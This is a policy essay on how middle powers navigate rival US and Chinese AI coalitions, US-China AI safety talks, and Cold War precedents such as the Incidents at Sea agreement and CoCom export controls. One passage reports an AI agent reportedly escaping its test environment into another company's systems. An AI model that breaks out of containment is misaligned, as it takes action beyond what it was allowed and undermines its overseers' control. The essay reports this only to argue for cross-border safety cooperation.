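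None of this makes the principle wrong, because a right to choose between products does not oblige anyone to sell them, and there appears to be no report of Beijing telling a WAICO member to leave Pax Silica. But a country that replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones would be just as exposed as before.

### Paying for the ability to switch

Middle powers argue for dealing with both sides because relying on one supplier leaves them exposed. A sole supplier can threaten to cut them off, and the threat may work without being carried out, because the buyer's government learns to avoid giving offence. A second supplier limits the damage from a cut-off and also makes the threat less likely, since threatening a buyer that can switch achieves little.

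Keeping a second AI supplier costs money, which a government has to weigh against the risk of being cut off by its first. In an invented example, the second supplier adds $50 million a year to the government's AI bill, and a sudden cut-off would cost the government $1 billion without a fallback and nothing with one. The second supplier is then worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. An official in an allied capital might have thought 5% far too high for American models before June 2026, when a ban on foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models led the company to disable them for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

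### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Buying from both powers is only one way to reduce the risk. In February 2026, before WAICO existed, Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues set out four strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

A country can specialise in something that others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan has with TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. This works very well when it succeeds, but it takes heavy investment and a correct guess about which part of the supply chain will matter in ten years. A country can also lose what it has built. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

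A state can align with one superpower. According to the paper, this may be the most rational course for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to bargain for American models and data centres. A state that aligns has less room for manoeuvre, may have to adopt the superpower's standards, and is excluded from whatever the rival bloc controls. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able to provide access". It advises getting the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending them. The Pax Silica declaration contains no such guarantees or conditions.

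Countries that reject both blocs can share sovereignty by pooling money, computing power and rules, as EU members do with supercomputers and the AI Act. A group is harder to isolate than a single state. But its members have to trust one another and keep their agreements, and even EU members remain "overwhelmingly dependent" on American cloud companies.

The last strategy is to hedge by combining technology from several foreign suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. Open-weight models make this easier because a government can adapt several of them to its own language. According to the paper, hedging suits rich, technically skilled states such as Japan and Singapore, because American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models have to be made to work together. Buying from all sides may also lead all of them to distrust the government.

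The Chatham House paper discusses hedging between suppliers, which is different from belonging to two coalitions. Japan, for example, is a founder of Pax Silica and not a member of WAICO, but it can still hedge between suppliers. The paper therefore makes a good case for buying from both sides but a much weaker one for joining both coalitions.

### The Brookings plan for a third source

*Middle power AI agency* (September 2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, goes further and proposes that middle powers build some alternatives of their own. It accepts that they will always depend a good deal on the United States and China. The aim is to stop that dependence from becoming "subordination", in which a state stays formally independent but loses practical control of the systems it relies on.

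Its remedy is "modular sovereignty", in which countries are independent at a few chosen layers of the stack and accept foreign suppliers at the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and computing power, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and transport, where American companies are less entrenched than in chatbots.

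China is a formidable competitor, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price and recommends selling to customers who care who controls the system. A grid operator, for example, might refuse a Chinese-controlled system however cheap it was.

Demand would come from public purchasing. EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". If governments committed part of that spending in advance, companies could borrow against the orders, much as Airbus relied on early commitments from airlines.

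Brookings acknowledges several difficulties with the plan. It would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the likeliest European funds could provide only tens of billions. It would build on Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI project that would remain exposed to US controls because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The first EU gigafactories are not expected to open until around mid-2028. Washington might also retaliate by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage members.

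A funding gap of that size makes the full programme doubtful. The purchasing scheme is more plausible because it redirects money that governments already spend. But they would still have to agree to buy one another's products, and Brookings itself describes years of European governments failing to cooperate on AI.

The plan gives Brookings an unusual objection to the draft letter. The letter rules out "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so officials could fairly read it as covering a European-Japanese project that had nothing to do with Beijing. The official who spoke to Reuters was talking about a Chinese initiative, so the letter is probably meant to cover only Chinese initiatives, but a government would be wise to ask before signing. Brookings wants middle powers to keep working within Pax Silica and does not suggest that they join WAICO.

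### Why an ultimatum might backfire

Some analysts support the American coalition but not the ultimatum. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" three days after the letter leaked, according to GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). But he doubted it was wise to tie the coalition to a choice between the United States and China. He said many governments already worry about relying too much on Washington, and they would be betting on Trump policies that "might not have staying power".

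Bremmer argues that a government asked to give up an option permanently wants something equally permanent in return, and that a non-binding declaration is not a credible offer because it doesn't bind the next administration.

Ryan Hass, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2013 to 2017, warned in late 2025 that too much American pressure on Southeast Asia to limit Chinese technology "could well achieve the opposite of its intended result". Countries might turn to Chinese AI instead, he wrote in *US-China AI Competition* (2025) for Fulcrum, the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. He also thought it would be dangerous for the region to be seen as aligned exclusively with one power.

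These are forecasts, and neither man gives an example of a country that changed suppliers because Washington pushed too hard. Hass's forecast is more convincing for models than for chips, because an irritated government can replace an American model with a Chinese one fairly easily but will struggle to find equally good processors elsewhere.

An ultimatum also carries a risk for the government issuing it that quiet pressure does not. If Kazakhstan received the letter and kept both memberships, Washington would have to either expel a country whose minerals it wants or reveal that its threat was empty.

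### Free-riding, duplication and hidden dependence

One objection is that countries dealing with both sides free-ride on those that restrict their trade. Dutch and Japanese companies give up Chinese sales to keep sensitive technology away from China's military. This benefits every country that fears China's military, including those that still sell to China and perhaps pick up the lost business. If enough governments did this, the countries losing sales would reasonably stop restricting them. The draft letter hints at this complaint when it insists that membership is a commitment, but no US official seems to have made the argument in full.

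This complaint is serious when made against rich states that rely on American military protection, but weak against Kazakhstan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Europe, Japan and South Korea can answer that they contribute plenty, since the American AI industry depends on their lithography machines, memory chips and wafers. A remedy that fitted the complaint would require members to enforce export controls, whether or not they attended meetings in Shanghai.

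Another reply is that duplicate systems are expensive and work badly together. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) warns that a more divided AI market could bring instability and "reduced interoperability". This is a strong argument against building a complete national stack, but a weaker one against buying from two existing suppliers. Brookings largely concedes the point about national stacks, advising middle powers to use foreign open-weight models where they can adapt them cheaply and securely. Forcing countries into blocs would also create duplication. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told Global Times that Washington's approach could produce "two separate sets of AI standards", with the whole world bearing the cost.

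The hardest objection to answer is that neutrality may only hide dependence. Chatham House warns that lock-in can happen "through stealth", as an organisation's data formats, software connections and staff training gradually come to fit one supplier's products. A government might belong to both coalitions and still need years to move its hospitals to a different system.

Mixing suppliers can even leave a buyer more exposed. A Chinese model running on American chips depends on both countries, and either could hold up the next upgrade. Diversification protects a buyer only if it has alternatives at the same layer, such as two models that can do the same job or two sources of chips. Open-weight models make that affordable for software. Hardly any country can manage it for the most advanced chips, so most hedgers are hedging only the upper part of the stack.

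How far they can do even that depends on what the superpowers are trying to achieve. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that people within each government still disagree about what winning the AI race would mean, and that military victory is one of the competing definitions. If that view prevailed in Washington or Beijing, officials there would probably see a country that buys from both sides as a security risk. Chatham House already recommends hedging only to states that face no immediate threat to their existence.

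## The case for keeping safety outside the rivalry

A second supplier protects a country from being cut off, but not from someone abroad using an AI system to attack its hospitals. To address dangers of this kind, some American and Chinese analysts propose that Washington and Beijing keep a separate channel for safety while they compete over chips and models. If safety can be separated in this way, a country could join either bloc, willingly or under pressure, without losing much protection.

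*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two would share some of what they learn. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now.

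### From shared dangers to a narrow channel

One reason to keep safety outside the rivalry is that AI can cause harms that cross borders. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026), also for Carnegie, notes that recent models have found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that criminals could misuse such a model anywhere, whether it came from San Francisco or Shenzhen. Chinese officials worry about these models too. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure.

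But Chen's first warning was about rumours and hostile content that threaten China's "political security", which Washington would not call a safety problem. He was also partly worried about what "some countries" could do with these models, which is a fear of the rival. The dangers that both governments share are therefore narrower than the word "safety" suggests, and are mainly misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and systems that malfunction.

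Each side also gains by warning the other. Suppose an American company discovers that a common type of AI agent can break out of its test environment. If it tells Chinese developers, an agent in Shanghai is less likely to escape and damage networks in Chicago. A warning can also prevent a misunderstanding. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that a government might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate before it learns the truth. The incentive to warn is much weaker for software flaws, because an intelligence agency that finds one in a rival's network may prefer to keep it secret and use it.

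Xiao, who is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. This is good evidence that AI accidents spread between organisations, but weaker evidence for cooperation between governments, since anyone can download an open model without asking the Chinese government for help.

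Supporters argue that the exchange can be narrow enough to give away no real advantage. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would start with cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these risks, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Singer would exclude from the exchange the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models.

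Sheehan thinks these talks can also reduce the pressure on each government to cut its own precautions, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none. He does not expect either side to take the other's word, but he thinks an expert can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

If all this is right, joining a bloc need not hinder safety cooperation. Nothing in the Pax Silica declaration stops a member from warning China about a dangerous model. Cooperation would become harder if safety work moved into the coalitions. A country that left WAICO under pressure from Washington, for example, would lose its say in that organisation's technical standards. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the US-China exchange separate from both WAICO and any American-led coalition for AI rules.

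That would protect the channel but leave most countries out of it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, cited in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of technological powers. A channel between two governments is quicker to set up, but a middle power would depend on one of them to pass on any warning.

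### Rules for rival navies

The Cold War provides several tests of whether rivals can keep safety separate from their competition. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes bumped, and aircraft made threatening passes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

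The US–Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement required captains to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes, and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. Neither navy gave up a ship or revealed a secret. Politicians had taken more than two and a half years to get the talks started. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the negotiators then needed only two nine-day sessions, because naval staffs ran the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

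Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review violations, and these meetings continued through the worst period of late Cold War relations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes what happened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the review was the place to seek redress and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach.

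The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but turned down the more extravagant social events. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the review, it stopped, and that the US Navy had changed how its own aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

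Bloc membership did not prevent agreements of this kind. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed them with Moscow, including Britain, West Germany, Norway and Turkey. The alliance did not treat those members as disloyal.

The agreement never guaranteed good behaviour. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. But a navy that broke the rules did so in front of the other navy, which could photograph it and complain at the next review. AI developers in one country usually cannot see what happens inside a laboratory in another, so a similar agreement on AI would lose much of what made this one work.

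### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly to prevent an unauthorised launch. A rogue Soviet officer with a nuclear weapon would also threaten Americans, so some US officials wanted Moscow to adopt the same precaution. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the principle in a public speech, where Soviet officials could learn of it.

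Washington shared the idea of the locks but not the designs, because the details of a lock can show an enemy how the weapon arms itself and perhaps how to get around the lock. The same problem came up after 2001, when the George W. Bush administration considered giving the technology to Pakistan but chose to provide security equipment and training instead. Pakistani officials were also wary, because an American lock might contain a hidden off-switch.

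Sharing the idea was useful because Soviet engineers could build their own version. Much AI safety knowledge is probably similar. If a Chinese laboratory learns that a certain kind of test exposes a certain kind of failure, it can design its own test. But the nuclear precedent suggests that governments will refuse to share knowledge when the benefit lies in the details.

### Chernobyl and early notification

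The Soviet government said nothing to the outside world when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes established that the contamination was not theirs and asked Moscow about it. That evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement admitting an accident.

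The warning about Chernobyl came from instruments in neutral Sweden, not from any agreement with the Soviet Union. Once other countries could detect an accident, the Soviet Union gained little by staying silent and lost a good deal of credibility. Negotiators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then quickly produced the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which opened for signature on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the explosion. Both superpowers signed it that day, and it came into force a month later.

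When an accident releases radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety, the convention requires the government to immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside this duty, although governments may report them voluntarily. Governments therefore have to share the facts their neighbours urgently need, but not their most secret technology.

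The international treaty on reporting nuclear accidents has no penalty for silence, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident.

Governments agreed on the nuclear convention quickly in 1986, which is encouraging for people who want an equivalent for AI. But other countries could detect the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl, and an AI failure may leave no such evidence. A company could shut down a misbehaving system and fix the fault without anyone outside knowing, so a duty to report would depend far more on honesty than the nuclear convention did. Chernobyl also suggests that governments may not accept such a duty until after a disaster.

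### Safety equipment under export control

Responding to an accident may take equipment as well as information, and that equipment may need an export licence. One week after Chernobyl, Soviet contacts telephoned William Whittaker, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose robots were already cleaning up the damaged Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Anderson, in *U.S. Slow To Ease Export Controls On High-Tech Items*, reports that US approval took six months. By then the clean-up was nearly over, and Whittaker's robots never took part.

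Within a year of the call, 5,000 workers had absorbed 125,000 rem of radiation, an average of 25 rem each, which is five times the present annual limit for American radiation workers. Nobody can know how many of those doses the robots would have prevented. Soviet robots had proved largely ineffective at the site, and the American ones might have failed too. The delay came from the American licensing system, so it does not show that CoCom, the Western export-control committee, refused anything.

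CoCom's lists did cover safety equipment. A study of West German views, written in 1990 as the two Germanies prepared to unite and published by the National Academies in Washington, reported that West German inspectors had found East German reactors in such bad condition that operators had to close parts of some plants at once. Bringing the others up to Western standards required, among other things, powerful computers to simulate accidents for training and to control a reactor during a real one. CoCom restricted such equipment because it had military uses too. The lists also covered technology for measuring and controlling emissions from East Germany's lignite power stations.

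The controls infuriated West Germans. One member of parliament said that an accident at the Greifswald nuclear plant was far more likely to kill his fellow citizens than a Soviet missile. The West German government demanded the release of every item that could make the reactors safer, and suggested case-by-case approval with inspections to confirm where the equipment was. The study's evidence here is interviews and press reports about what the control lists covered, which is weaker than a documented refusal of a particular shipment. On this evidence, CoCom members controlled some safety equipment and West German officials believed the controls were dangerous, but it is unclear how often the controls stopped a delivery.

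These cases make it harder to argue that safety can be kept apart from technological rivalry, and the same problem already exists in AI. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The refusal is understandable, because a model that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. But as a result, Chinese engineers could learn about a danger through a narrow exchange and still be denied the best tool for dealing with it.

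### What happened at Geneva

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer says the US side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy officials who wanted to get rid of export controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, says the Chinese diplomats simply "complained" about the controls. McGuire concludes from the meeting that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports similar criticism from others, who expect China to use engagement as cover for its objections.

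These accounts come from Americans, but Chinese statements support the central point. Neither side kept to shared dangers at the meeting. Beijing's own summary included a strong objection to American restrictions on chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the United States raised China's misuse of AI and that both governments acknowledged the technology carries risks.

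MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations for the drift into politics and trade, and they want each government to send senior officials together with real technical experts. That would help if the Chinese foreign ministry just picked the wrong people, but if Beijing sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about chips, adding engineers would not change its aim.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance from an otherwise modest process. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only over when and how to make the announcement. This closely fits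 Sheehan's idea of parallel action. It also means neither side gave up much by making the statement. McGuire doubts the statement can serve as a model, because he thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both powers would give up the advantages of AI.

### Chips in exchange for safety

China wants chips and the United States wants safer Chinese models, so an obvious deal is for Washington to ease its export controls in return for Beijing's promise of stricter testing or limits on dangerous models. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between experts who think safety talks require looser controls and others who want to maintain or tighten them. The writer Sebastian Mallaby favours loosening them in return for a safety pact.

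The case for such a deal is that good intentions may not be enough. Safety testing takes time and computing power, and a lagging country has strong reasons to spend both on catching up. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls their biggest constraint, so chips are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer. A deal would also openly address the subject that dominated the Geneva meeting.

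Both Carnegie authors reject a "chips for safety" deal. Singer writes that Washington should turn it down in 2026 as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain on AI is neither realistic nor desirable. He thinks the talks should rest on an agreement that extreme risks are real and that managing them serves both countries, because a government that believes this does not need to be offered chips to act. He sees signs that China increasingly believes this. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said their results resembled his company's.

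Sheehan argues that the safety problem keeps changing as models improve, so progress takes sustained effort by people who want to solve it. He writes that a half-hearted concession to another government "simply won't work", and that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only a trade.

This argument is persuasive about research but less so about simpler measures. Companies obey many rules they dislike, and a Chinese developer could publish its test results or report accidents whatever its motives. But the bargain is unequal, because Washington could count the chips it delivered and China would keep them, whereas careless testing might go unnoticed for years. A deal would need a way to check compliance, and McGuire thinks any agreement on AI limits would be impossible to verify.

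MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same principle to the United States, arguing that Washington should not use safety talks to press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. To separate safety from the rivalry, the United States would have to stop using safety as an argument for weakening Chinese competitors, as well as keep export controls off the agenda.

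### What a safety exchange could reveal

Even a conversation without bargaining might help the rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. Safety research may make AI more capable in general, or help one country more than the other. A joint project may also expose secrets about important technology or give a hostile participant an opportunity to do harm.

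Testing for dangerous abilities is a good example. To test whether a model can help design a new pathogen, testers have to know what useful help would look like, and a detailed test could guide someone trying to build that ability. A government that shares its results also reveals what its best models can do.

Sheehan accepts this and proposes weighing the two effects. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. His figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. When an exchange looks too risky, he would shift the conversation to general approaches to testing, much as Washington did with nuclear locks. Singer wants the US government to consult AI companies about what is safe to reveal. The companies know the technology best, but they also have commercial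 reasons to call things secret.

### A wider lead before an agreement

McGuire does not oppose talks, and like the Carnegie authors he would keep export controls off the agenda. He disagrees with them about how to make the talks succeed. He thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, so he wants "maximum pressure", with export controls tight enough to widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that a frightened Beijing with little leverage would then accept an agreement constraining its own AI in return for "even modest constraints" on American systems, and would comply for fear of what the United States could do with superior models.

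He supports this with Cold War history. Nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States had far more nuclear weapons at the time, which fits his argument. But the Soviet Union also responded by quickly building more missiles, and the first treaty limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the two sides were roughly level. A China that felt threatened could just as easily put its effort into catching up.

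An unequal agreement would also be hard for Beijing to accept. Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments defined by the United States alone. Washington, for its part, might not offer even modest limits on its own companies. In November 2026, President Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

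The timing of pressure also matters. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, because technical cooperation needs a minimum of political confidence. Events in 2026 suggest that the leaders, at least, can tolerate considerable friction. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened chip controls shortly before the November summit, and that Trump and Xi still agreed on "minimum guardrails". However, it is harder for the two countries' engineers to discuss a dangerous failure frankly than for their presidents to agree on a phrase.

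## Did CoCom keep technology from its targets?

The case for making countries choose depends on allies being able to keep technology from a rival, as does McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before reaching an agreement with China. From 1950 to 1994, CoCom tried to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its controls probably held Soviet microelectronics back by a few years, but a lot of restricted technology still got through. Most of the estimated cost to American companies came from lost sales to friendly countries, not to communist ones.

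### A committee without a treaty

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries founded CoCom, which began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), they relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. CoCom eventually had 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

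The committee kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods. A CIA paper on CoCom notes that members rarely argued about the first two lists, because the goods on them had obvious military uses. They argued about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and machine tools.

CoCom members had to vote unanimously to add or remove an item. That made sense for additions, but it let a single member keep an outdated item on the list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 study, warned that other members would then officially accept the control but enforce it loosely.

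The most advanced listed goods needed CoCom's approval, but for some less advanced ones a government only had to give the committee 30 days' notice before shipment. For the least advanced goods, it could approve the sale on its own and report the figures afterwards.

CoCom could not punish companies. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters, and some did so much more seriously than others. American companies that were unsure about a product tended to apply for a licence or give up the sale, while foreign companies were more likely to ship it. The National Academies thought the weakest point was the sale of controlled goods to countries outside CoCom, which could pass them on.

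Washington tried to close that gap with re-export controls on American goods and, in some cases, on foreign products containing American parts. No other major member did this. Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and Britain objected, and three of them passed laws to protect their companies from the American rules, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. They preferred to make the importing country's government responsible for stopping resale.

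### Aid as leverage, and the stricter list for China

The allies had complied more readily at first. In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold prohibited goods to the communist bloc. Western Europe was still rebuilding with American money and relied on American protection. The National Academies conclude that governments in that position were not inclined to challenge US export controls. The threat was strong because the aid was large and already arriving, whereas members of Pax Silica have so far received few tangible benefits that they could lose.

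American influence was also at its height when China entered the Korean War. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, the United States led the creation of a sister committee, ChinCom, whose restrictions on China were even tighter than those on the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential".

The extra restrictions on China made little sense once the Korean War was over. China could get many of the same goods through the Soviet Union, so the restrictions cost Western exporters business without denying China much. Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped them in May 1957. Most other members followed, and CoCom absorbed ChinCom that year.

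### From the list to a Soviet factory

Governments could also ask CoCom to allow the export of a listed item. If an American company in the early 1970s wanted to sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, it would first apply to the US government. If the machines were too advanced for the US to approve alone, and officials supported the sale, they would ask CoCom for an exception.

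The other members then had about eight weeks to ask questions about the machines, the buyer and the intended use. Large governments had their own engineers to advise them. Smaller ones often consulted companies in the same industry, which led to suspicions that those companies were learning useful information about their competitors. Members might insist on a less capable model or restrict how the buyer could use it, and any one of them could block the sale.

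The American firm Bryant Grinder sold such machines to the Soviet Union with the Nixon administration's permission. Precise bearings are used in ordinary industry and in the instruments that guide missiles. Lind and Mastanduno write that the machines likely helped the Soviets improve their ballistic-missile guidance. It is harder to say how much they helped, since Soviet engineers were working on the problem anyway.

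During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The United States consistently requested more than all the other members combined, and many allies suspected that it was trying to get into the Soviet market first. The National Academies panel looked for evidence of this and found none. After the invasion of Afghanistan, members agreed to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, though they could still grant them for Eastern Europe.

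Leakage is controlled technology reaching its target by any route, legal or not. Exceptions are the easiest form of leakage to count and to stop, while the other routes depended on deception.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB connections wanted machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to track. The organisation approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary 50.8% owned by Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading company.

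King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists two batches of machines. The first, dated April 1981, contained four computer-controlled milling machines and cost $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The second batch, dated April 1983, contained four smaller machines and cost $10.7 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computer controls and software.

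CoCom banned the sale of milling machines that could move a tool along more than two axes at once. The first four machines Toshiba Machine exported had nine axes, and the others had five. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for less sophisticated machinery. Both companies got their licences, and the machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.

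Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of the rules. France later defended its sale by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom "did not work very well". A company that obeyed the rules could therefore lose business to a competitor that broke them in another member country.

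The fraud came to light in 1987, possibly because an employee of the trading company had reported it to CoCom. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and King's College London puts the lost business at more than $100 million. Executives resigned at Toshiba Machine and its parent company, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

The criminal penalties were tiny by comparison. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could charge them only over later shipments of parts and software, because the three-year limit for bringing charges over the machines had run out.

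The sale certainly happened, since company officials admitted falsifying the documents. The damage is much less certain. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use. American officials also contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. The Soviets may have been able to make quiet propellers without the machines, which may only have helped them make a larger number or make them more cheaply.

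### Front companies and diverted computers

Other technology reached the Soviet Union through traders who bought it for a false customer and sent it on, often through neutral states. The best-documented is Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimates that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

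In late 1983 Mueller tried to divert seven VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, to the Soviets, who wanted them for designing microchips. He had bought the computers through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east, but by then Mueller had been supplying the Soviets for years despite the controls.

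The Pentagon identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in such diversions. It also counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviets had acquired over about a decade. This equipment was worth more to them than finished chips because they could use it to keep making their own. But some of the equipment and materials were not controlled. Before 1980 the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon that chips are made from.

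### The Soviet shopping lists

Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the KGB's technology directorate who spied for France under the code name Farewell, showed Western governments how organised the Soviet effort to acquire their technology was. His documents reached Washington in the summer of 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Soviet Military Industrial Commission ran the main programme. It collected requests from 12 defence industries, set priorities and budgets, and passed the lists to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. In the mid-1970s, one request was for technical documents on the IBM 370, the model for the Soviet Ryad computers. In the late 1970s the commission set aside roughly half a billion roubles a year for such purchases, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion.

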